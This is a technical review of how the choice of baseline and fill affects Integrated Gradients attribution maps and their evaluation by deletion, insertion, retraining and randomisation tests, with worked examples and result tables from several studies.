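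The linear case also suggests why training images and uniform noise did well in the Distill tests. In a linear model, EG with training images gives the same scores as IG with the mean image as its baseline, and the mean image is close to the mean fill. The average ImageNet pixel has a value of about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so uniform noise, which averages 0.5, gives nearly the same scores. A black baseline is much further from the mean fill. Inception V4 is far from linear, so this can only be part of the explanation. In a linear model, the blurred baseline would have beaten the others in the test with the blurred fill, but in the Distill tests it only tied.

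### Tabular data, where uniform noise did badly

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, 2021) ran a similar comparison on tabular data instead of images. Their five datasets covered human movement recorded by a waist sensor, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam e-mail and defendants' risk of reoffending. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including IG. They applied three of the methods to a small neural network with one hidden layer and the fourth, KernelSHAP, to a support vector machine. They chose a shallow network because deeper ones tend to dampen input noise, which would have hidden the effect of the ablation.

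One study replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Uniform noise and maximum-distance baselines often failed to clearly beat a random baseline, while constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines generally did well.

Haug and colleagues note that the result for uniform noise contradicts the Distill tests. They suggest that a uniform distribution is too simple to resemble real tabular data, so its baseline values fall outside the data, and that the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier. In their reading, baselines closer to the data distribution give better maps. This explanation fits the training-data baseline well, but it fits the Gaussian baseline less well because they centred the noise on the record they were explaining, so the noise doesn't follow the distribution of the data as a whole.

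Skewed features are another possible explanation, which would also reconcile the two studies. Suppose a feature counts how often a word appears, ranges from 0 to 100 and averages 1. Uniform noise over that range averages 50. A linear model with weight $w$ then gives the feature a score of about $-50w$ in an e-mail without the word, and about $-47w$ in an e-mail that uses it three times, which is unusual. Both scores are large in magnitude, so the feature ranks above others that are more informative about the particular e-mail. Pixel values have no such long tail, and their average is close to the middle of their range.

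The good scores for constant baselines may have a similar cause. Haug and colleagues rescaled the continuous features to mean 0, so a zero baseline is the average record. Because columns have no natural neighbours, they computed the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orderings and averaged the results. The constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically, since a strong blur approaches a constant.

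The study gives little information about some of the combinations. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. KernelSHAP did worse on datasets with many features, whatever the baseline, because it needs many more samples there. The study presents its explanations as hypotheses about these experiments, not general rules.

### Rankings on image networks

No formula gives the best attribution map for a deep image classifier, so Picard and colleagues measured how much deletion scores depend on the fill, the values that replace deleted pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The fills included single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the fill. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick a fill that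 makes a preferred method rank first.

Across 11 fills and 14,000 maps, the order of the methods on ResNet50 changed far less for insertion than for deletion. On a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, deletion rankings were as unstable as on ResNet50, and insertion rankings depended more on the fill than they had on ResNet50. The researchers think the transformer's design and training probably explain the difference.

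Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the direction of deletion matters as well. They deleted patches either from the most important down or from the least important up. In the second case, a good map keeps the output high for as long as possible. Their example compares IG with the plain gradient and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time:

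| Fill | Deleted first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from a random training image | Most important | IG | LRP | Gradient |
| Patches from a random training image | Least important | LRP | Gradient | IG |
| Patches from an image generator | Most important | LRP | Gradient | IG |
| Patches from an image generator | Least important | IG | LRP | Gradient |

IG is best in two of the four tests and worst in the other two. Changing only the fill or only the direction switches it between best and worst.

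Where a test stops can also matter. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) tested IG, occlusion and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using an inpainting fill that reconstructs missing pixels from the ones around them. IG's curve fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off. The review contrasts this with occlusion and LRP, which it says do not run into adversarial examples. So IG's top pixels may be ones that easily disturb the network rather than the main evidence for the label. A test that stopped early would favour IG, but a complete test might not.

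### Unrealistic images

A more basic objection applies to every fill. A photograph with some of its pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the image is strange. Sturmfels and colleagues take this objection from Hooker and colleagues, who argue that an ablation test cannot separate the two causes.

The problem matters more because it doesn't affect all maps equally. Suppose a test replaces 5% of the pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 4,470 pixels. A smooth map might put them all in one square, where filled pixels border original ones in about 270 places. A speckled map scatters them, which raises that number to about 17,000. The scattered pixels could disturb the network much more, even if they carry less evidence. Deletion tests may therefore reward speckled maps, and IG maps are often speckled.

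A random ranking gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because random pixels are scattered too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ranking in a comparison of several attribution methods, using zeros and random noise to replace pixels. It concludes that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the drop in output, and treats this as one of the most serious flaws of the test. But a random ranking is only a fair control for attribution maps that are equally scattered.

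Picard and colleagues measured how unrealistic the images become during insertion and deletion tests. For each altered image, they took the distance between the network's internal response and its nearest response to a known image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images, since the output is highest while little of the photograph is missing.

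Insertion rankings may be so stable because the test starts from an image made entirely of fill and rewards methods that quickly restore something the network recognises, which depends less on the choice of fill. If so, the stability is a poor reason to trust the test, because most of the score reflects how the network handles strange images. Deletion uses more realistic images, but its rankings change with the fill.

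Sturmfels and colleagues answer the objection partly by noting that IG and EG have the same weakness, since their blends are unrealistic too. That doesn't make the ablation tests more reliable. If a network responds oddly to a half-dark photograph, the IG map and the ablation test may both reflect that response, and a good score would only show that they agree. Other researchers retrain the network on the altered images, which brings its own problems, or look for a more realistic fill.

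### Can a better fill rescue the test?

Several groups have tried using generative models to replace pixels without making the image look strange. *IBO* (2024), for example, proposes a diffusion model for microscope images of tissue, which fills each removed region with plausible tissue. *IBO* argues that the usual fills make evaluations inaccurate because they produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

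Blücher and colleagues suggest comparing fills without an attribution map. They replace randomly chosen patches, a few at a time, until none of the original image is left, and average the network's probability for the original label over these steps. They call this average the R-OMS score and treat a high value as a sign that the network can still interpret the altered images.

The choice of fill affected the ablation score more than any other part of the set-up. The typical variation was 0.188 between fills, compared with 0.074 between numbers of patches, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between patch shapes. Two ResNet50 networks with the same design but different training also reacted very differently to patches of the mean colour. One had been trained on heavily altered photographs, and it remained confident of the right label even when most of the image was covered. A fill that looks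 unnatural to a person can therefore be harmless to one network and disruptive to another.

A high score can also mean that the fill removed very little. A fill that restored the original pixels would get the best possible score, since the output would never drop. A generator that repaints a goldfinch's missing wing from the rest of the bird comes close to this. The score therefore measures how much evidence remains at least as much as how natural the images look.

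Picard and colleagues find the same conflict between the two aims. They compared the usual fills on how much information each removed, measured by the drop in the network's logits, and on how unrealistic it made the images. The fills that removed more information also produced less realistic images, and none did well on both counts.

They also argue that generative fills are unsuitable in principle, using a well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good map for this classifier highlights the snow. If the test deletes the snow and a generator fills the gap with more snow, the output hardly changes and the correct map gets a bad score. If the test deletes the dog instead, the generator may put snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, one map selected scattered pixels and the other selected structured regions, but the generator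 rebuilt almost the same picture from both, so both maps got the same deletion score.

This objection is strong when the deleted region is large or easy to guess. It also raises the same choice for fills that conditional baselines raise for attribution. A generative fill measures how much a region adds to its surroundings, while a constant fill measures how much the network uses the region. IG and EG maps also measure how much the network uses a region, because their baselines ignore the rest of the image, so a generative fill tests them on something they don't measure.

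Picard and colleagues propose an alternative, a fill computed separately for each network. They search for an image that makes every activation in the next-to-last layer zero, so the output contains only the last layer's constant terms. The search keeps the image's mix of coarse and fine detail at the dataset average and changes only how that detail is arranged. This resembles the search for a maximum-entropy baseline, but it aims for zero activations instead of an uncertain prediction. The network-specific fill gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying realistic.

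They want such a fill because the usual ones carry information of their own. In their test, a ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most images that consisted only of fill. But every network gets a different new fill, so a difference between two networks' scores may come partly from their fills. The search may also fail to find the best image, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Subtracting one score from the other

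Blücher and colleagues noticed that deleting the most important patches first and deleting the least important first are informative under opposite conditions, so they don't rely on finding a perfect fill. When replacing random patches already makes the output collapse, deleting the patches a good map ranks highest can't make it fall much faster, but deleting the lowest-ranked patches first can keep it high for much longer. With a gentle fill, deleting the highest-ranked patches first is more informative.

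Blücher and colleagues therefore define the symmetric relevance gain as the area when the least important patches are deleted first minus the area when the most important are deleted first. Deleting the least important patches first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, so the gain equals DiffID if both parts use the same fill. They report that the gain ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 combinations of fill and other settings.

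Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills on ResNet50 and found the ranking as unstable as before. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' results to the fills tested in that study, which they say tend to remove little information.

In the two-pixel example, the gain for a map that ranks $x_2$ first depends on the output after replacing $x_1$ minus the output after replacing $x_2$. This difference is $1.80 - 0.64 = 1.16$ with the black fill, $2.05 - 2.14 = -0.09$ with the mid-grey fill and $-0.45$ with the blurred fill. Subtraction cancels anything that lowers the output equally in both directions, such as a general reaction to strange images, but it doesn't cancel the effect of $x_2$ being far from black and close to grey.

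Rankings can still be stable when the methods differ enough. Møller and colleagues compared IG, RISE and their own method, Ra-NEM, on a ConvNeXt network, using insertion minus deletion with three fills:

| Method | Noise fill | Zero fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The order is the same in every column, and the paper concludes that the ranking appears stable. But the gap between RISE and IG shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur, and methods that were closer together could easily have changed places. Ra-NEM is a small network trained with all three of these fills to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores, so its lead is not surprising, whether or not those scores measure the right thing.

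### Sweeps over baselines in 2026

Most of these studies keep the baseline fixed and vary the fill, but two papers from 2026 keep the fill fixed and vary the baseline. Kim and colleagues tested IG and two other path methods on ResNet-18 with three baselines, and the table gives all the DiffID scores. Guided IG changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Spectral IG, which the paper proposes, starts with the main structure of the difference between the image and the baseline and adds the finer parts later.

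| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline, and the choice of baseline also affects how the methods compare. With a black baseline, which most papers use, Spectral IG beats IG by 0.189. With a blurred baseline it beats IG by only 0.010, and with a mean-colour baseline Guided IG is the best of the three. Changing IG's baseline from black to blurred almost doubles its score, which is a larger gain than switching from IG to Guided IG with the black baseline.

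The test may have favoured the blurred baseline. If the insertion half started from a blurred image, as is usual, the baseline was similar to the fill, as in the Distill tests. The mean colour has no such advantage with either of the usual fills, and it still scored much higher than black. Its score is therefore stronger evidence than the blurred baseline's that black was a poor baseline for IG on this network.

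Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines with their entropy-regularised variant of IG on two networks, EVA-02 (a transformer) and ResNet101 (a convolutional network). The table gives results for four of the baselines. "Overlap" is how well the map matches the object's outline, and higher is better. The Gaussian baseline here is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it doesn't depend on the input.

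| Network | Baseline | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Black | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.132 |
| EVA-02 | Mean colour | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.123 |
| EVA-02 | Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.091 |
| EVA-02 | Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.558 | 0.032 |
| ResNet101 | Black | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |
| ResNet101 | Mean colour | 0.490 | 0.328 | 0.156 |
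| ResNet101 | Uniform noise | 0.455 | 0.329 | 0.166 |
| ResNet101 | Gaussian noise | 0.457 | 0.330 | 0.158 |

The constant baselines, including white and a random colour, gave nearly the same scores as black on both networks. Uniform noise raised the insertion score on EVA-02 by 4.5% but lowered it on ResNet101 by 7%. Its overlap with the object fell by 31% on EVA-02 but was the best of all twelve baselines on ResNet101. Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101.

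The scores also conflict within a single network. On EVA-02, uniform noise did better than black on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test and the overlap, so reporting only one of the three could favor either baseline, depending on which was reported.

The insertion and deletion scores in this sweep vary much less than IG's scores in the previous one, probably because entropy-regularised IG doesn't multiply by the difference from the baseline. The small differences between constant baselines may therefore not hold for ordinary IG, where changing the baseline's colour can remove an object's pixels from the map.

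## Tests with planted features, retraining and randomised models

Judging attribution maps by eye avoids having to choose a fill, but people tend to prefer maps that highlight what they would have looked at themselves. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates the danger with decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small patch planted in the top left corner. The patch's brightness is $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so it is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed the patch from the test images, they found that the network had relied heavily on it.

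An edge detector followed by some blurring produced a map that outlined the digit, which looks like a sensible explanation. EG with training images as baselines instead highlighted the corner patch, which the network had used. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its map would be the same for any classifier.

The example shows that EG with training images can find a planted feature. It doesn't compare baselines, but the same dataset could be used to do so. With a black baseline, IG gives the patch a score of zero in every picture of a 0, because the patch is black there, even though the network can recognise a 0 by its black patch. A white baseline likewise gives the patch a score of zero in every 9, where the patch is white. If the training set has equal numbers of each digit, the patch in a 0 differs from the patch in 90% of the training images, so EG can give it a nonzero score.

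### A synthetic benchmark with 18 measures

Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG, the plain gradient and a random ranking on artificial data. Each example had 60 random features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label was a linear function of the features. They trained a model on 900 examples and tested the maps on 100. They drew 200 background samples for EG because the scores changed little beyond 100 to 200.

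The benchmark comes with the SHAP software and has 18 measures. All of them mask features, so they are ablation tests too. Half keep the top-ranked features and half remove them. The measures rank features by positive scores, negative scores or absolute values, and replace each masked feature with its mean, a value from another example or an estimate from the other features. The table shows four of the measures, and higher is better for all four.

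| Measure | Fill | EG | IG | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | Mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive | Mean | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Remove positive | Estimate | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute | Estimate | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |

EG came first on 17 of the 18 measures, and IG narrowly won the other. Erion and colleagues report that EG was significantly better, with $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin, $19/2^{18}$. This calculation doesn't account for the size of the margins, which is only 1.7% in the first row. It also assumes that the 18 measures are independent, although all are computed from the same maps of the same model. On a second dataset, with independent features, EG came first or tied for first on every measure.

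This result distinguishes between two choices of baseline, since EG and IG differ only in their baselines. But the test is weak, because in a linear model EG depends only on the average baseline, and the features here average zero. If IG used the usual all-zeros baseline, the two methods could differ only where the model was nonlinear.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to deal with the unfamiliar images that ablation creates. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, their unfamiliarity should no longer lower its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better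 map.

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Retraining on images altered in the same way raised the second figure to 63.53%. Hooker and colleagues take this improvement as support for their objection to ordinary deletion tests, but the retrained network may also have learned to use pixels that the original network ignored.

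On three image collections, IG and the plain gradient both did worse than a random ranking at every level of pixel removal from 10% to 90%. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, so that strong negative scores also counted, both methods did slightly better than random. The biggest gains came from averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image.

These results compare attribution methods but not baselines, because every IG run used a black baseline. The runs also used only 25 steps, which is too few for some networks, so numerical error may explain some of IG's poor results.

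Few people run ROAR on many baselines because it takes so much computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in all. Comparing six baselines on ImageNet, at five levels of removal with five networks each, would take 150 training runs. It would also need a map for each of the 1.28 million training images under every baseline. At 500 samples per map, that is about 640 million gradient evaluations per baseline.

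### True to the model or true to the data

ROAR can give an accurate map a poor score when features are correlated. If the model is again $3x_2$ and $x_3$ is an exact copy of $x_2$ in the data, an accurate map gives $x_2$ all the credit and $x_3$ none. ROAR removes $x_2$ and trains a new model, which learns $3x_3$ and does just as well. This makes $x_2$ look unimportant, although the original model used only $x_2$.

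Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, so that a sharp drop appears once every copy is gone. This works if the map ranks the copies close together. In the example, the accurate map ranks $x_3$ last, so the drop comes only at the end.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an attribution should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", the same choice as with conditional baselines. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines "true to the model" as giving credit only to features the model uses. IG and EG are true to the model in this sense. ROAR measures how much a new model can learn without certain features, which is closer to a question about the data.

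*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds uses for both Shapley values that account for correlations between features and those that ignore them. One experiment used gene activity data to find which genes really mattered. Shapley values that account for correlations found more of the right genes with a lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Shapley values that ignore correlations did better with an elastic net, which shares its weights among correlated features. So credit can spread over related features through either the attribution method or the model.

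### How the shape of the removed area affects ROAR

Accuracy after retraining also depends on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random pixels from photographs of birds with removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depends on the network. With half of each image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. The pixels around scattered holes reveal what is missing, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

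A map can therefore get a better ROAR score just by becoming smoother. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps without running the network again, which can't add information about it. Blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to remove some of its biases.

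This bias is the opposite of the likely one in ordinary deletion tests, where scattered holes may disturb the network more than a single block. It could make a speckled map from one noise baseline score worse than a smoother map from many baselines, even if both were equally accurate. Blurring all the maps by the same amount before the test would reduce the smoother map's advantage.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another weakness. The retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map picks out a goldfinch exactly, the hole has the goldfinch's outline, and the network may learn to recognise it. The map would then score worse than a less accurate one.

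### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that takes less compute and needs no fill for removed pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

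IG's result depended on how they compared the maps. For a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in the IG map after they had randomised several blocks of Inception V3. The rank correlation between the absolute scores also stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that the rank correlation for IG fell to nearly zero after randomising only the last layer.

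The baseline explains why the outline survives. In a linear model, IG gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If the weights are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the average absolute score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert w_i (x_i - x'_i)\rvert \approx 0.8\, s\, \lvert x_i - x'_i\rvert .$$

The average absolute map of a random linear model shows the difference between the input and the baseline, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black and the photograph's edges when it is blurred. On MNIST, a black baseline also gives every black background pixel a score of exactly zero in any network, which makes maps from different networks look alike.

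The formula implies that the choice of baseline affects the test, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't vary the baseline. They compared attribution methods, and found that the plain gradient passed while guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed.

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, varied the baseline and kept the attribution methods unchanged. To explain why a network classified a fruit as an apple and not an orange, they used an image generator to turn the apple into a realistic orange that otherwise stayed close to the original, and took this orange as the baseline. The map should then highlight the colour, since both fruits are round. These baselines beat the existing ones on several measures and did better in the randomisation test. However, they used the classifier to train the generator, and baselines from a generator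 trained without it failed the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the baseline's dependence on the classifier.

### An accurate map that fails

Passing the randomisation test doesn't make a map accurate, and an accurate map can also fail it. Sturmfels and colleagues show the latter with a version of MNIST designed so that an accurate map would look random. They scattered noise at random positions through each image and made its intensity encode the digit. A trained network reached more than 99% accuracy, but its EG map, with training images as baselines, looked just like the map of a network with random weights. Anyone applying the test by eye would therefore reject EG.

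The comparison relied on pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that pictures can hide differences in sign. A signed rank correlation might have distinguished the two networks. The broader objection still holds, because nobody knows what an accurate network's map should look like on ordinary photographs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) confirms that the result of the test depends on the data. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label, so the right answer is partly known. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. The study compares methods and does not rank baselines.

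### Particle collisions

Scientific data can partly test attributions without planted features, because researchers already know which measurements should matter. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a small network on about half a million simulated particle collisions to distinguish those that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks from ordinary background collisions.

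One study compared an all-zeros baseline with an average over 200 background collisions, 20 from each of ten processes. A third baseline gave common processes more weight. Zero is a poor choice for such data because some measurements can't be zero, and for an angle, zero is a specific direction.

All three versions ranked the total sideways momentum first, as physicists would expect, because the heavy quarks carry so much energy. But the zero baseline left the lepton's momentum and the missing energy out of its top features, although both should be high in these collisions. It put the masses of particle jets in its top five, although these hardly distinguish the two kinds of collision. The unweighted background average also ranked the masses too high, while the weighted one ranked them much lower.

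Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, both background averages gave higher accuracy than the zero baseline. The weighted average was slightly better than the unweighted one. An ordinary ablation test showed no clear pattern, probably because many features carried overlapping information.

This experiment does isolate the effect of the baseline, since the network and the formula stayed the same. Background events did better than zero, but the experiment didn't include noise or the full training mix. As in ROAR, a weakness of retraining is that it measures which features are useful for the task, and the original network may have used others.

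### A chaotic system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calculates reference explanations from the equations of the Lorenz-63 system. The network forecasts the system's three variables a short time ahead. The researchers used the equations to work out the true slopes, which measure how strongly each variable affects the forecast. They put these slopes into the formulas for the plain gradient, the input times the gradient, and IG to get a separate reference for each type of method.

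Each type agreed best with its own reference. With one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation excluded, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong one. A gradient map that disagrees with an IG map may therefore be a correct measure of something different.

The finding shows a difference between attribution methods but does not test the choice of baseline, since IG used only the mean state as its baseline. Varying the baseline would not have tested that choice either, because a new baseline would change the IG reference along with the map.

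The network's scores were often furthest from the references where its forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there without learning the right slopes. A map that disagrees with the physics may therefore accurately show a network that learned the wrong physics.

The paper also reviews a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues that did change the baseline. Their network estimated the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. For the 2022 map, a baseline of 0°C everywhere gave attributions that covered much of the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the attributions highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, showing where 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial climate. With 2025 as the baseline, the scores were small because the two years differed by only 0.3°C.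 All three maps make physical sense, so we can only choose the best baseline after deciding which comparison to explain.

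## Comparing baselines that cost different amounts to compute

For the ablation tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for every baseline. That is usually plenty for a black baseline but may be too few for noise or training images, so a low score can mean that the baseline is poor or that its map needs more samples. Sturmfels and colleagues asked how to compare baselines fairly when some need more computation than others, but left the question to future work.

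Their results are still useful, because training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines on the top-k tests even though the maps from these two baselines probably had more sampling error. More samples would probably have widened the lead. If a random baseline had done badly, the result would be much harder to interpret.

### Equal budget and equal convergence

An equal-budget comparison gives every baseline the same number of samples and shows which one makes the best map with that many. An equal-convergence comparison keeps adding samples until the scores stop changing, so it shows which baseline is best when sampling error is negligible.

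The two comparisons can rank the same baselines differently. Suppose we measure insertion minus deletion, so that a random map scores about zero, and assume that the score is proportional to the correlation between the computed map and the exact one. If the sampling error is unrelated to the true scores, the score after $k$ samples is

$$S(k) = \frac{S_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + k_0/k}},$$

where $S_\infty$ is the score of the exact map and $k_0$ is the number of samples at which the error varies as much across pixels as the true scores do. Take invented values of $S_\infty = 0.30$ and $k_0 = 5$ for a black baseline, and $S_\infty = 0.36$ and $k_0 = 300$ for training images:

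| Samples | Black baseline | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The curves cross at about 670 samples. The black baseline is the better choice for a company that has enough compute for 100 samples for each of a million images. A researcher who wants to know which baseline better represents missing pixels needs the bottom rows, where training images do better, because a test with 500 samples would wrongly favor the black baseline.

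A score could get worse as more samples make the map more accurate, because maps with too few samples are speckled and deletion tests may give speckled maps better scores.

Comparing baselines at equal convergence also requires a rule for when to stop sampling. Erion and colleagues stopped at 200 background samples because their EG maps changed little beyond that. Random error always seems to level off because each extra sample reduces it by less, but going from 200 to 800 samples would still halve it. For comparing baselines, a better rule is to keep doubling the number of samples until each baseline's score changes by much less than the difference between the baselines' scores.

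In an equal-budget comparison, the accuracy of a map depends partly on how the gradient evaluations are divided between baselines and steps. Martino and Tschiatschek estimated EG from 8 baselines with 16 steps each, or 128 gradient evaluations. Drawing a new baseline for each of the 128 evaluations would usually give a more accurate map.

Myana and colleagues compared attribution methods, though not baselines, with the same compute budget. They combined each method with SmoothGrad and allowed 200 forward and backward passes, split into 10 noisy copies with 20 steps each. They then measured how much a small change to the image could alter the map. On ResNet101, the combination made IG's maps more stable, lowering this figure from 0.69 for ordinary IG with 200 steps to 0.28, but it made Blur IG's maps less stable, raising the figure from 0.18 to 0.31.

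Default settings can give methods very different amounts of computation. Murphy and Shrestha used the default settings for every competing method except Blur IG, and took IG and EG from Captum. With Captum's defaults, EG would have had 5 samples and IG 50, so a low score for EG in that comparison would be weak evidence against its baselines.

### What gradient evaluations leave out

A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through the network. It is a good unit of compute because it doesn't depend on the hardware, but it doesn't account for any other work a method does or whether the evaluations can run in parallel.

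Myana and colleagues timed several methods on ResNet101 with an Nvidia A100 chip, using 1,000 images and a batch size of 64. The last column shows how many steps each method could take in the time IG needs for 200.

| Method | Time per step | Time for 200 steps | Steps in equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.6 ms | 0.32 s | 200 |
| Blur IG | 9.4 ms | 1.87 s | 34 |
| Guided IG | 31.7 ms | 6.34 s | 10 |

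Blur IG is slower than IG with a blurred baseline because it blurs the image at every step instead of once. Guided IG is slower because it needs the gradient at one point to choose the next. This rules out parallel computation for a single input, as *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) acknowledges. With thousands of images to explain, processing many of them in parallel would still remove much of the disadvantage.

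Batching can affect runtime more than the network or the chip. Kim and colleagues ran IG one evaluation at a time on ResNet-18, a much smaller network, with a newer Nvidia chip, and 200 steps took 1.05 seconds, more than three times as long as in the table. Their method, Spectral IG, took 16% longer than IG because it also has to build its path.

Counting gradient evaluations can also overstate how long a method takes to run. *IG2* (2024) describes a method that builds a baseline and a path for each image by matching the network's internal response to reference images. The method needs about 20 times as many gradient evaluations as other path methods, but takes only 10 to 20 times as long as IG because it can process references together in a batch.

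Some baselines also require computation before the first gradient. Tan's search for a maximum-entropy baseline runs once per model, so its computation per image becomes negligible over a large dataset. This doesn't happen when each image needs its own search. Murphy and Shrestha, for example, choose their method's noise level separately for each image. They look for the largest level at which the model keeps at least 95% of its output, and each level they try takes 10 forward passes. A noise baseline should remove the evidence, so it would need the opposite rule, but the search would take about as much computation.

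### Weighted Integrated Gradients

Tran and colleagues developed Weighted Integrated Gradients, which uses extra computation to determine how much to trust each baseline. It has six baselines per image: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its four corners and two images of uniform noise. The version of EG in their experiments is the unweighted average of the six IG maps.

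To score a baseline, the method masks pixels in the order its map ranks them and finds $D$, the number of masked pixels that halves the model's output. The baseline's weight is proportional to $1/D$. If one baseline's map needs 1,000 masked pixels and another's needs 3,000, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A binary search finds $D$ quickly, but it assumes that the output falls steadily as more pixels are masked. This isn't always true. In Fong and Vedaldi's truck example, the score rose after they blurred the bumper.

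On ResNet50, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.044 for EG and 0.029 for Weighted IG. Weighted IG also did better on the other six networks, with an average improvement of 27%.

Weighted IG improved on EG but took 5.7 times as long, averaging 3.45 seconds per image over the seven networks compared with 0.60 for EG. Dropping the baselines with low weights gave slightly better scores but saved no time, because the method has to compute and score every map before it can drop any.

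Both methods compute the same six IG maps, so a count of gradient evaluations would miss the extra work, which consists of forward passes. For a 224-pixel image, a binary search takes about 16 passes per baseline, or roughly 100 in total. The searches are probably slow because each pass needs the result of the previous one, while the gradients for IG can run in batches.

Tran and colleagues say their method trades time for accuracy, but they compare methods with the same number of baselines and different running times, so their results can't show whether the weighting is the best use of the extra time. In 3.45 seconds, EG could average about 34 baselines. A fair test would draw the extra baselines from the original mix of constant colours and noise, or from the training images, which the experiment left out.

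The deletion score also favours Weighted IG, because the method gives the most weight to maps that lower the output quickly when their top pixels are masked, and the deletion test measures the same thing. Using one fill to set the weights and a different one for the test would make the comparison more independent.

The overlap between the map's top pixels and the object's outline gives some independent support, because measuring it requires no fill. It rose on every network, by 6% to 19%, and on ResNet50 from 0.390 to 0.448. However, a map can fit the object better without describing the network better.

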